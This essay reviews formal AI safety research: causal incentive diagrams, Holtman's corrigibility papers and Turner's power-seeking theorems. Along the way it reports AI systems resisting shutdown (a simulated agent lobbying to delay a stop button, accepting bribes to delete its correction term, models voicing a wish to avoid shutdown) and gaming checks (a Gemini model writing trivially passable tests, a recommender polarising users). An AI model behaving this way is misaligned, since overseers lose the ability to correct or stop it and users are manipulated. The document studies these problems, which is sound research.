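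*Discovering Agents* exposed a deeper problem in the group's own leading example. The AAAI paper had considered a recommender that might make users' opinions more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. It proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The redrawn diagram had no path from the recommendations through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so by the paper's test the system had no incentive to manipulate. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually train such a model on past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations change people. If people reacted differently, the predictions would differ, and so would the system's policy. By the new definition, the system is then influencing its users in a goal-directed way, despite the missing path. The AAAI paper had warned that the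 predictions must leave out the effect of earlier posts, but the diagram is the same whether they do or not.

Kenton and colleagues concluded that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and on its applications, of which they listed six. They also addressed an objection that Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, had raised privately in 2019. Many learning systems combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts their reward. A modeller might reasonably draw the critic as the only agent. The test would then wrongly find that the system has no incentive to influence the world, when the actor and critic together do try to influence it. To correct such mistakes, Kenton and colleagues proposed a procedure that works out the right diagram from experiments, which change how the system's actions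 affect the world and record whether its policy adapts. This makes the analysis more trustworthy, but it requires much more than following the arrows on a diagram.

### Who used the diagrams

Nearly all the early applications came from people close to the project. Everitt did not co-write three of the applications listed in the AAAI paper. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the AAAI paper, also co-wrote one of the three, and Marcus Hutter, Everitt's co-author on reward tampering, co-wrote another. Only the third, Holtman's, has no such link. Everitt co-wrote four of the six applications in *Discovering Agents*.

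In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman drew a diagram of his agent with its safety layer and found that it fitted the same agent without the layer equally well. A diagram records which variables influence the score but not the formula that combines them, so a correction term inside the formula may not appear in the diagram. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), he reported that indifference methods had been much harder to draw than he first expected. He kept the notation but began describing agents with two diagrams instead of one.

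The most substantial outside use concerns social media. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether a system that maximises long-term engagement might learn to change its users' opinions. They chose the diagrams because these represent causes instead of correlations, and because one diagram can cover many algorithms. Their first sketch had only the system's record of clicks, its recommendations and its rewards. They imagined two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice out of interest and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records for the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. They therefore added a hidden node for the user's opinions, which recommendations influence and which in turn influences later clicks.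 This gave them the path for an instrumental control incentive. In a simulation, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users early so that its later recommendations would succeed more often.

Everitt and colleagues' other intended application was fairness. Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender affects neither the school nor the grade. The test finds a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though race is not one of the system's inputs. Removing high school from the inputs removes the incentive. Carey and Everitt also co-wrote the main sequel, a 2022 paper on unfair predictions.

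Interest revived somewhat in 2025, when two teams applied the diagrams to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studied a training method meant to stop a model from learning harmful multi-step plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The paper's theorem uses the instrumental control test to show that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step.

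In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then the program. It learned to write tests that were trivial to pass under ordinary training, but not under MONA. The analysis appears here in the design of a training method for language models, which is about as close to practice as any of the formal work on incentives has come. But Sebastian Farquhar had co-written both of the group's 2022 papers described above, so the idea had not spread far from the people who developed it. Farquhar and colleagues also advise against training today's systems this way, because the risks that MONA addresses are still limited and the method may reduce performance.

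The second team, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), all at the Korean university KAIST, had no such connection. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, they have a language model use the working group's software, PyCID, to draw a causal influence diagram of its task before acting. The method then converts the diagram to text and adds it to the model's instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark of harmful coding requests, the refusal rate rose to 47 per cent, from 31 per cent with an ordinary safety prompt, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 54 to 42 per cent. The team clearly adopted the notation and the software. Its procedure checks diagrams for errors such as loops but uses none of the four incentive tests, so it does not depend on the theorems.

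### Why the diagrams did not spread further

Nobody seems to have asked researchers why they didn't use the diagrams, so any explanation has to rest on what those who did use them reported. Obscurity is an unlikely cause, for the reasons given at the start. Difficult mathematics is not a convincing explanation either, because users can skip the technical proofs, and Kasirzadeh and Evans managed well with the published tests. Language models didn't make the method inapplicable, since both 2025 papers apply it to them.

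A more likely cause is that the theorems apply only after the hard part, drawing the right diagram, is done. By then the answer is usually obvious, and Farquhar and colleagues call the proof of their MONA theorem straightforward given the diagram. Holtman struggled to draw the right diagram, and in the recommender example even the method's inventors published one that did not settle their own question. Kasirzadeh and Evans gained most from noticing that a node was missing, which a careful modeller might have noticed without any theorem. Engineers choosing between two designs also need to know how strong an incentive is, which the tests don't measure.

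Outside uptake also looks smaller than it was because the group tended to bring in people who were interested. Its web page invites anyone working on a related topic to join its meetings, and its co-authors come from Oxford, Toronto and Imperial College London as well as DeepMind. A student at Imperial who took up the diagrams and published with Everitt would count here as an insider.

### The group's later work

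Carey and Everitt's 2023 definition of human control already relied less on incentives. They preferred to define control by an agent's behaviour and its consequences, because people can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals or assuming that it maximises anything. *Human Control* found some readers outside the group, including Nayebi. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* compares its looser definition with Carey and Everitt's, and acknowledges that Carey and Everitt's definition rules out an agent that resists shutdown for a while before complying.

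*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. This is the same condition as the older test for an instrumental control incentive. Other papers from the group define deception and harm.

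The group's best-received recent result is a 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment to cope robustly with changes in it. Their paper received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. *General agents contain world models* (2025) continues this line of research and cites at least four of the group's papers. In March 2026 the Causal Incentives Working Group's web page still listed the 2024 result first.

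## Holtman's corrigibility papers and the mathematics barrier

Koen Holtman lacked the institutional support that the work on influence diagrams had. He held a doctorate in software design and had been an experimental physicist, a standards negotiator and a systems architect. In 2019 he quit his job to live on his savings and work on problems he liked. He explained this in his first LessWrong post, which announced his first paper on AI safety, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. In it he took up the problem that Soares and colleagues had left open four years earlier and claimed to resolve its major points. If difficult mathematics kept people away from formal work on shutdown, this 35-page paper of definitions and proofs should be the clearest case.

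### A car factory with a stop button

Holtman's running example is an agent that manages a car factory for 25 time steps. People in its world like petrol cars at first, but after six steps they decide that petrol car production should stop, and they press a button. The button changes the agent's reward function rather than cutting the power. A petrol car is worth 2 points before the press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. The agent can also spend a tenth of its capacity on lobbying to make the press come earlier or later.

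| Action in one step | Points before the press | Points after the press |
|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby | 18 | −18 |
| Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent does not learn. Holtman calls it superintelligent only in the sense that it has a perfect model of its small world and computes the best plan.

In the standard setting, each step of lobbying delays the button press by 0.6 of a step, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If it never lobbies, it earns 20 points in each of the first six steps and 10 in each of the other 19, which gives a discounted total of 139.7. Its best plan scores 157.0. It builds petrol cars at full capacity for one step, lobbies for delay in the next twelve, and builds at full capacity for one more before the press comes, after step 14. Lobbying lowers a step's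 reward by 2 points, but each extra step before the press adds 10. When each step of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the agent ends up lobbying every other step and the press never comes.

Designers could remove the incentive by making electric cars worth more after the press. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbies for delay if an electric car is then worth 1.5 points, lobbies for an earlier press if it is worth 2.5, and does not lobby if it is worth exactly 2. But the designers would have to find that value before switching the agent on, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over the choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the compensation itself, at the moment of the press.

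Write N for the reward function before the press and S for the one after it. The agent's full reward function has three cases:

- before the press: N
- in the first step after the press: S + f
- in every later step: S

The correction term is

f = V(N) − V(S)

where V(N) is the discounted reward that an agent still pursuing N could expect from that moment on, and V(S) is the same for an agent pursuing S.

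Suppose the press comes after step 6, with 19 steps left. An agent that kept building petrol cars under the old rewards would expect 173.0 points, and one that switched to electric cars would expect 86.5. The correction adds the difference, 86.5 points, so the agent that switches expects the same total as it would have without the press. At the start, the agent expects 185.6 points no matter when the press comes, and any lobbying lowers that total. In the simulations, it builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the press and switches to electric cars, however much lobbying power it has.

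The 2015 version of utility indifference uses a similar formula, but it starts from the agent's last action before the press and calculates the value expected if nobody had pressed the button. Holtman found that this fails when the agent is certain the press is coming, because the condition "nobody presses" then has a probability of zero and the expected value is undefined. Leaving the conditions out creates another flaw. If the agent has just built nine petrol cars while lobbying, the formula counts them at 2 points each on one side and −2 on the other, which adds a bonus of 36 points to the press. An agent with enough lobbying power will hasten the press to collect that bonus sooner. Holtman's term avoids both problems because it starts from the world just after the press.

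### What the proofs cover

Holtman argues that the agent satisfies all five of the 2015 desiderata, using both proofs and engineering arguments. The proofs show that the agent acts like one with only the normal goal until the shutdown button is pressed, and like one with only the shutdown goal afterward. This covers the desiderata that the agent shut down when told to and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

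Whether the agent meets the demands that it neither prevent nor cause the press depends on how people build the button. The correction makes the agent indifferent to the press, so a small side benefit can lead it to interfere. In one simulation, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it lowered that step's car production by 1 per cent, but interfered if doing so raised production by 1 per cent. Holtman's remedy is to design the button so that interfering with it takes a lot of effort. For example, a remote centre could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, with silence counting as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

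He also reran the 2015 example in which an agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the agent loses a gamble. His own agent judges the gamble only by its odds, and may build the arm if the chance of winning is at least one half and building it carries no penalty. He acknowledged that this behavior fails the third desideratum, though designers could again suppress it by heavily penalizing it.

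The remaining desideratum concerns successors and subagents. The 2015 model placed the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing could alter it. Holtman put it inside the world, as data that the agent or anything else might overwrite. He then proved that if there is some chance the button will be pressed, the agent has a reason to protect the whole function, including the part that applies only after a press.

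A large enough bribe can defeat this protection. Holtman illustrated this with a creature he named the Bribal Cat, which offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Another creature, the Unstoppable Weasel, chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does. No agent can be corrigible in a universe with the weasel, so the theorems assume that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact.

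Before the press, the agent also plans as if N will apply forever. It upgrades the petrol line in step 6 if it can, although it will never use the upgrade. For the same reason, it won't give up even one petrol car to protect the electric line, which it will need after the press. Holtman therefore added a sixth desideratum, that the agent preserve the equipment it needs for shutdown, and added a second term, g, to N. This term deducts 10,000 points in any step in which an agent pursuing S could expect fewer than 5 points from then on. With g, the agent protects the electric line, and it builds a second petrol line only if it can stop that line later.

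But S counts only finished cars, so the agent has no such reason to make a petrol engine factory stoppable. Here Holtman relied on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of what they build. He called stopping such subagents safely a complicated topic and asked for more work on it.

Holtman found the most surprising problem when he could not finish a proof without assuming that the physical world reacts in the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. If the assumption failed, the agent would sabotage itself. The correction subtracts V(S), so the agent gains by making V(S) smaller. It can do this by building a device that detects an agent with reward function S and slows its production of electric cars. Because the real agent contains the full three-case function, the device goes off only in the agent's calculation of V(S), where it lowers the result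 and so inflates the correction. In an appendix, Holtman redefined the calculation so that the imagined agents are physically identical to the real one, which removed the need for the assumption.

### Two easier papers

Holtman recognised early that his notation put readers off. The first version of the 2019 paper used the notation of Soares and colleagues. In April 2020 he kept the underlying proofs but rewrote the paper in the more common notation of Markov decision processes, hoping to reach a larger audience.

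Three months later, in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, he replaced the stop button with an input terminal through which people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. The first part of the paper also appeared as a conference paper. The agent has a fixed outer function that uses the latest upload and adds a balancing term whenever the upload changes. Leaving out the mathematics of self-protection shortens the definition to two lines. The paper reuses the car factory example with fewer actions. Holtman points out that the design makes the agent safer but not the world. If people change their minds again and upload the petrol-loving function, the agent will go back to making petrol cars, even if that risks runaway global warming.

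Even with the shorter notation, Holtman calls one condition surprisingly difficult to put into unambiguous words. The condition concerns how well the designers have isolated the terminal, and one of the two safety properties depends on it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) drops the balancing term. Its agent instead plans in a deliberately false model of the world, in which its reward function will never change, and then carries out the plan in the real world. Holtman later recommended his forum posts on this idea as the best technical summary of the 2019 paper, because they show that the earlier agents can also be understood as planning in a false model.

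### The objections of 2019 and 2021

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied at length in the announcement thread, objecting that the approach makes an "extraordinarily strong assumption" about designers' ability to choose an agent's utility function. Developers of a neural network choose only the objective they train it on. Gradient descent then adjusts the network bit by bit to score well on that objective, and the resulting network may pursue a different goal that happened to fit the training.

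Hubinger had partly misread the paper. He thought it was about agents whose goals concern only abstract mathematical objects, similar to a type of agent that Holtman uses for comparison. When Holtman questioned this, Hubinger reread the paper and recognised that the correction term was the main idea. He still thought that, even with a good penalty for resisting shutdown, the hardest part would be making sure that the trained model learned to behave accordingly.

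After reading Hubinger's paper, Holtman conceded that there could be a "loss of fidelity" between the training objective and the agent. He preferred to train the agent first and then alter its software to add the safety layer. He thought this would be fairly easy for an agent with an identifiable part that scores possible outcomes, but he didn't know whether or how anyone could do it for a neural network. Hubinger replied that the network might be too opaque to alter, might act dangerously before anyone added the layer, and might learn to switch the layer off. Holtman answered that training could take place in a virtual environment and that the layer gives the agent a reason to preserve it. He offered no solution to the harder problem, the opacity of networks.

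The two also discovered that they meant different things by corrigibility. Holtman distinguished "button-corrigibility", in which an agent does not interfere with a set procedure for changing its goal, from "preference-learner-corrigibility", in which an agent keeps improving its understanding of what people want. These properties can conflict, because an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to find out why people are thinking of pressing it.

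In 2021 Holtman wrote a forum post that mapped the many meanings "corrigibility" had acquired. He linked to his 2019 paper, which he presented as a design that meets more of the original desiderata from the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, disputed who had coined the word, then said he had never seen Holtman's paper and would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed.

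Turner, whose power-seeking paper was about to appear at NeurIPS, agreed that the claims were very large. The abstract describes a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", which Turner read as a claim about real machines. He thought this would be an absolute breakthrough if it were true. But he suspected that Holtman had proved a much narrower result, that an agent with a known model of a known environment is indifferent to the event "button pressed" if someone has already identified that event. He asked how an advanced agent would tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

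Holtman answered that his agent makes no such distinction and stops at any press, because he would rather accept an occasional accidental shutdown than trust a machine-learning system to recognise people in every emergency. He agreed that the theorems concern formal properties under stated conditions, and pointed out that the abstract restricts them to non-hostile universes. In his view, his critics wanted mathematics to guarantee perfect safety, which it can't do, while he, as a former safety engineer, was content to lower the risk.

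Turner then explained that he had had about half an hour to read and reply, that he had read about six pages, and that he was judging the abstract, not the paper. He still considered the abstract's claim unusual for a mathematical paper and said it made him hesitate to read on. Holtman had sought out this audience, and two of its best-known members voiced doubts before finishing the paper. The only commenter under the post who discussed the equations in detail liked the paper.

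### The AI Alignment Awards

In November 2022 the AI Alignment Awards announced $100,000 in prizes for research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues a different goal from the intended one, and on corrigibility, with an emphasis on shutdown. Holtman commented under the announcement that the technical problem of corrigibility was mostly solved. When a reader asked for the papers, he posted an annotated list of work by himself and others. He blamed the 2015 paper for a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard, arguing that it proved only that one design fails, not that corrigibility is impossible in general. He advised people to start with the paper on counterfactual planning and to read his own 2019 paper later, if at all.

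Two readers responded. One doubted that the problem was solved and hoped to read a paper within a week, but did not promise to. The other commented after reading less than half of the 2019 paper. This reader called Holtman's writing admirably clear and thought it would be a big deal if he had solved the version that MIRI had failed to solve, but saw his work as a solution to a toy problem. The reader thought that the hard part is predicting which model a given training procedure will produce, and that a good utility function is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for that.

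The contest drew 118 entries, and its results are useful evidence on whether the field had lost its appetite for mathematics. Four entries on corrigibility won a total of $39,000 in 2023, of which $27,000 went to two entries built on theorems:

- Elliott Thornley won $16,000 for two theorems that generalise those of 2015, and for a proposal to train agents with no preference between futures in which the press comes at different times.
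- Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that no agent can always meet two reasonable conditions on indifference to shutdown without having circular preferences. The proof needs only one decision with four options.

An experimental paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues won $6,000 in the same category. They used language models to generate tests of other language models and found, among other things, that training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. The remaining $6,000 went to Elliot Nelson for proposing to make shutdown valuable to an agent as a way of having its beliefs corrected.

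The judges were willing to reward proofs but wanted them to be short. Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper and one of the judges, praised Snyder for distilling the problem into a minimal result and told Thornley that his entry would have been better if it were significantly more distilled.

### "Holtman's neglected result"

A 2023 survey of alignment research listed the work as "Holtman's neglected result". In response, a forum user asked for a technical summary because they had found none that stated the set-up and explained why the design met its requirements. Another user wrote one after spending an hour or two on the paper.

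This summary gets the simulation right. It gives the agent 10 points for a normal step and 8 for a lobbying step, instead of the paper's 20 and 18, because the reader subtracted the 10 points that electric cars earn in any step. The subtraction doesn't change the agent's choices. As in the paper, the countdown to the button press starts at 6, a lobbying step shifts it by 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reader's best plan for the uncorrected agent also matches the paper's, with one normal step, twelve lobbying steps and one more normal step.

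The reader concluded that the paper does not solve corrigibility, partly on the grounds that the correction term is essentially the utility indifference of 2015 and should inherit that method's failure to preserve shutdown behaviour in successors. This is a largely fair criticism of the correction term alone. Holtman's own simulation shows that, without g, his agent is indifferent between a subagent it can stop and one it can't.

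The reader's other reason was that g makes shutdown more valuable without a matching change in the correction, so the agent gains a reason to hasten the button press. This was mistaken. The term g is a penalty inside N, and the correction is calculated from N with the penalty included, so the agent cannot escape the penalty by hastening the press. Holtman replied along these lines, explaining that g protects the equipment needed after the press, not the button. He added that an incentive to hasten the press would have shown up in his simulations and made his proof impossible.

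Sharper criticism came later, in the comments on a new forum proposal for solving the shutdown problem. A commenter urged the proposal's author to build on Holtman's work instead of starting again from 2015, praised the proofs as intuitive, and offered to program any test case. The author replied that Holtman's formal model was substantially worse than MIRI's. The author argued that its many time steps force every proof through recursive definitions without adding any useful mechanism, and that a Markov decision process unrealistically assumes the agent can observe everything. The author had spent tens of minutes chasing definitions to establish the simple fact that, before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will pursue N for ever.

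The critic also supplied a test case in which the agent must choose between two machines at the start and can do nothing afterwards. One makes a petrol car at every step forever. The other makes petrol cars until someone presses the button, then switches to electric cars. The critic predicted that Holtman's agent without g would actively prefer the machine that ignores the button.

Holtman's definitions support this. Before the press, the agent values the future by N alone, but its model of the world still includes people pressing the button and the second machine reacting to it. Over 25 steps with a press after step 6, the machine that ignores the button is worth 18.6 points under N, and the one that obeys it is worth 14.0. In Holtman's own test of subagents, the stoppable one waited for a signal from the main agent, which made the two equally good under N and hid the problem.

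The term g reverses the agent's choice. A machine that makes petrol cars for ever loses points under S in every step, so the agent would incur the 10,000-point penalty each time. With the obedient machine, it would incur the penalty in only some steps. The critic had been less confident about the version with g, which passes the test on these definitions. But it does so because of a large constant that someone has to choose in advance, and even Holtman's defender found such patches unsatisfying.

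### Was the mathematics to blame?

When Holtman saw the label in 2023, he said he could not fully fault the world for neglecting a paper with "a lot of dense math". His readers' experiences give this some support. One gave up looking for a plain summary, another misread a central term after an hour or two of work, and a third complained about having to track down definitions. All three were used to formal arguments about AI, so a researcher who trains models for a living would probably have found the paper even harder.

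However, nobody appears to have asked such researchers whether the mathematics put them off, and the people in these exchanges who thought mainly about trained models gave a different reason. Hubinger understood the construction well enough to argue about it, and he objected to its assumption about training. The 2022 reader praised the writing but made the same objection.

People who are comfortable with proofs passed over the paper too. Hudson and Nayebi, for example, both leave Holtman out of their reference lists. Nayebi calls the work in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game, which is a different model from Holtman's. Thornley's prize shows that theorems about shutdown could attract money and attention in 2023.

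The easier papers of 2020 and 2021 provide something close to a natural experiment. If dense mathematics was the main obstacle, they should have received noticeably more attention. Holtman said in 2023 that they had also been somewhat neglected, and that this upset him more. But the terminology had changed along with the mathematics. After the exchange with Hubinger, Holtman decided that the word "corrigibility" had too many meanings and tried to avoid it in his technical writing. Neither follow-up paper has it in the title, so someone searching for work on corrigibility would have found the hard paper and could easily have missed the accessible ones.

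Researchers have continued to give "corrigibility" new meanings. Carey and Everitt, for instance, called their 2023 variant "shutdown instructability". A reader who thinks of corrigibility as a willingness to help people improve an agent's goals would find little of interest in a proof about indifference to a shutdown button.

Being an outsider probably hurt Holtman, even though Hubinger, Yudkowsky and Turner all answered him on the forum, which is more attention than many newcomers get. He lacked a reputation that might have persuaded sceptics to read the whole paper, and colleagues or students who would keep using the work. By 2023 he was busy with European AI policy and had no time to follow the forum's discussions of the subject. By mid-2024 the announcement had only four incoming links from elsewhere on the forum, two of them from comments.

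One of those links came from a widely read June 2024 post by Max Harms, with a score of 164, which introduced CAST, a proposal to train agents with corrigibility as their only goal. In notes on a podcast interview with Harms, Wilbin reports Harms's view that effectively nobody works full-time on corrigibility, so any paper on the subject has a small audience. Harms also considers it fragile to combine corrigibility with a separate useful goal, a combination that Holtman's correction term is meant to make safe.

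The doubt about training is the best-supported explanation. Hubinger raised it in 2019, and the 2022 reader raised it independently. Turner made a related point in 2021, arguing that advanced AI built with current methods would be much messier than an agent with an explicit utility function. None of them needed to follow the proofs to reach this view, and an easier proof would not have changed it. The mathematics mattered more for people who cared about the 2015 problem for its own sake. They had heard that the problem was unsolved, and checking an unknown author's claim to have solved most of it would have taken them several hours.

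## Turner's power-seeking theorems: the formal work that was noticed

Alex Turner began studying power-seeking while trying to explain a result in his own work. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he had designed attainable utility preservation, the side-effect penalty that Nayebi later built into his agent. It worked in tests even when Turner randomly generated the other goals that the agent had to remain able to pursue. He recalled in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that at the time he had no idea why. While working through small examples to find out, he realised that he was also studying instrumental convergence, the old claim that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as staying alive. He and four co-authors turned part of that claim into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which drew far more attention than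 Holtman's papers.

### Power as average achievable value

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One way leads straight to shutdown, which lasts for ever. The other leads to a junction with three rooms, A, B and C, and the robot must stay for ever in whichever room it enters. We know the layout but not the robot's reward function. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the score an optimal agent could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions:

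power of s = average over R of (1 − γ) × V(R, s′)

Here V(R, s′) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with reward function R collects from the next state s′ onwards. Multiplying by 1 − γ puts this total on the scale of a single step's reward. The sum starts at the next state because the agent can no longer change its current one.

As γ approaches 1, only the robot's end state matters. If each end state has a random reward between 0 and 1, a robot that has shut down can expect ½, because it has no choice left. A robot at the junction can pick the best of three rewards, which averages ¾, and one at the fork can pick the best of four, which averages ⅘. Entering room A also lowers the robot's power to ½, because using one option means giving up the others.

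This definition involves only the agent. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in this sense takes power from others. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### Counting reward functions by swapping

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, since the other three rewards can be arranged among the rooms in six ways. In the other 18, or three quarters of the assignments, a room has the highest reward, so a far-sighted optimal robot goes there and avoids shutdown.

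The proof swaps rewards instead of counting cases. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with room A's makes room A best. Swapping with B or C works the same way, so each assignment that favours shutdown yields three different ones that favour a room. The same swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so the assignments that favour a room must outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least three to one. With 1,000 rooms, the ratio would be at least 1,000 to one.

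"Most reward functions" is defined precisely using these swaps. The permutations of a reward function are all the functions that assign the same numbers to the states in some order. An option is optimal for most reward functions if, whatever function one starts from, at least as many of its permutations make that option strictly better than the alternative as make it strictly worse. The 2021 theorem guarantees only that avoiding shutdown meets this standard, and that if there are at least two other places to stay, it is strictly better for more permutations than shutdown is, for some starting functions. The three-to-one ratio comes from the 2022 sequel.

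The theorem gives every permutation the same weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to write some reward functions than others. An engineer who wants a robot to shut down, for example, will give shutdown the 4. The theorem therefore provides a starting assumption for someone who knows only which numbers the reward function contains. It doesn't show that three quarters of the robots people build will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues argue that good intentions may still not be enough, because it may be hard to identify the permutations that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

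### The conditions

The theorems assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states, an agent that observes the state fully, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. If the agent is impatient, the majority can reverse. Suppose the junction is worth nothing and the robot halves the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. Shutdown is one step away and the rooms are two steps away, so the robot prefers a room only if it is worth more than twice as much as shutdown. The robot now prefers shutdown in 12 of the 24 assignments, is indifferent in six and avoids it in six.

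A second theorem covers every discount factor, but it requires the options left open by one choice to contain an exact copy of those left open by the other, and few environments meet that requirement. Turner's example on AXRP is a person planning a trip to the shops who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. Anything the person could do after insulting the friend is also possible after asking politely, and asking keeps the lift available too.

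The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Turner and colleagues prove that in the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost kills the player, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death. They treat each "game over" screen as a separate end state because it shows the final board. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner replied that far-sighted optimal players would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. The same thing happens at the fork if we treat the three rooms as one end state, because the vote becomes a tie.

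Randomness can also prevent the result from applying. A critic on the Alignment Forum pointed out that if one of Pac-Man's ghosts moved at random, no strategy could guarantee any particular final screen. The death screen could then not be swapped exactly with a later one, as the result requires. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can break the required symmetry. Turner told Filan he suspected a slightly weaker conclusion would survive small irregularities, but he had not proved it.

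Even where the theorems apply, optimal agents do not always choose the more powerful position. An early version of Turner's forum post implied that they did, until Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, Turner's co-author, found the mistake. The published paper and Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), both include a counterexample. One path leads to a position with access to three end states and a power of ¾, while another leads more directly to two of them and has a power of ⅔. The second path is optimal with probability ⅔, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the third end state. Turner compares this to someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Upgrading the teleporter would increase this person's power, but most trips don't need the upgrade.

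### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and his supervisor Prasad Tadepalli noticed that the swapping argument requires only a decision procedure whose choice changes when someone changes a setting, such as the reward function. The agent need not be optimal. They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, for every setting that makes it favour the first set, there are n rearrangements of that setting that make it favour the second. These rearrangements must be valid settings, and different original settings must not lead to the same rearrangement. It follows that at least n times as many settings make the procedure favour the second set as make it favour the first.

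The example of the robot at the fork shows that this has little to do with good decisions. The table applies five rules to the 24 assignments and compares the robot's chance of ending in shutdown with its chance of ending in one of the three rooms.

| How the robot picks an end state | Shutdown more likely | Equally likely | A room more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Lowest reward | 6 | 0 | 18 |
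| At random among those worth at least 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| At random among all four | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Always shutdown | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule ignores the reward function in a way that favours shutdown, and no swap can change its choice. The random rule picks a random destination, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to driving to a randomly chosen place rather than turning the steering wheel at random. In Pac-Man, moving at random soon gets the player killed, but reaching a randomly chosen final screen usually requires surviving for a while first.

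They then considered learned policies, using the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The game is notoriously difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are so rare. Turner and Tadepalli asked whether an agent would still be in the first room after 1,000 steps. An agent that could bring about whichever screen had the highest reward would usually have to leave, because far more of the possible screens are outside the room than inside.

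A real algorithm must first discover how to leave the first room. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, explores too poorly to get out, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to explore the next three rooms and find a sword there. If its policy stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping their values will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expected Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game, to be even more retargetable.

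From this, Turner and Tadepalli predicted that as training methods improve, the methods will become more retargetable and the agents they produce will more often seek power. Current agents would then be safe mainly because they are incompetent. This argument rests on what the algorithms were already known to do in the game, and Turner and Tadepalli call it semi-formal. The further step to advanced real-world agents assumes that different rewards would train different internal goals into a network, and they label that step speculation.

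Whether an agent tends to seek power also depends on what a change of reward can redirect. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. An agent that chooses its first move by the reward for the move itself will pick something other than "down" for four fifths of the permutations of those rewards, even if going down is the only way to survive. An agent that chooses by later outcomes will tend to go down. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying but also less useful. They exempt agents that no change of settings can redirect, and they don't worry about an agent that seeks power in people's interests, such as a mapping robot that protects itself from being switched off.

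### How the work became known

NeurIPS accepted the first paper in 2021 as a spotlight, according to a note by Turner and colleagues, and published the sequel in 2022. By then, much of the AI safety community already knew the results. Turner had rewritten the forum post that introduced them for LessWrong's review of 2019, which covered 116 posts, and had written a review himself. Another reviewer called the post excellent and its notion of power basically correct, but objected that an MDP treats the world as a single object without parts, so it cannot show which features of the world make power useful.

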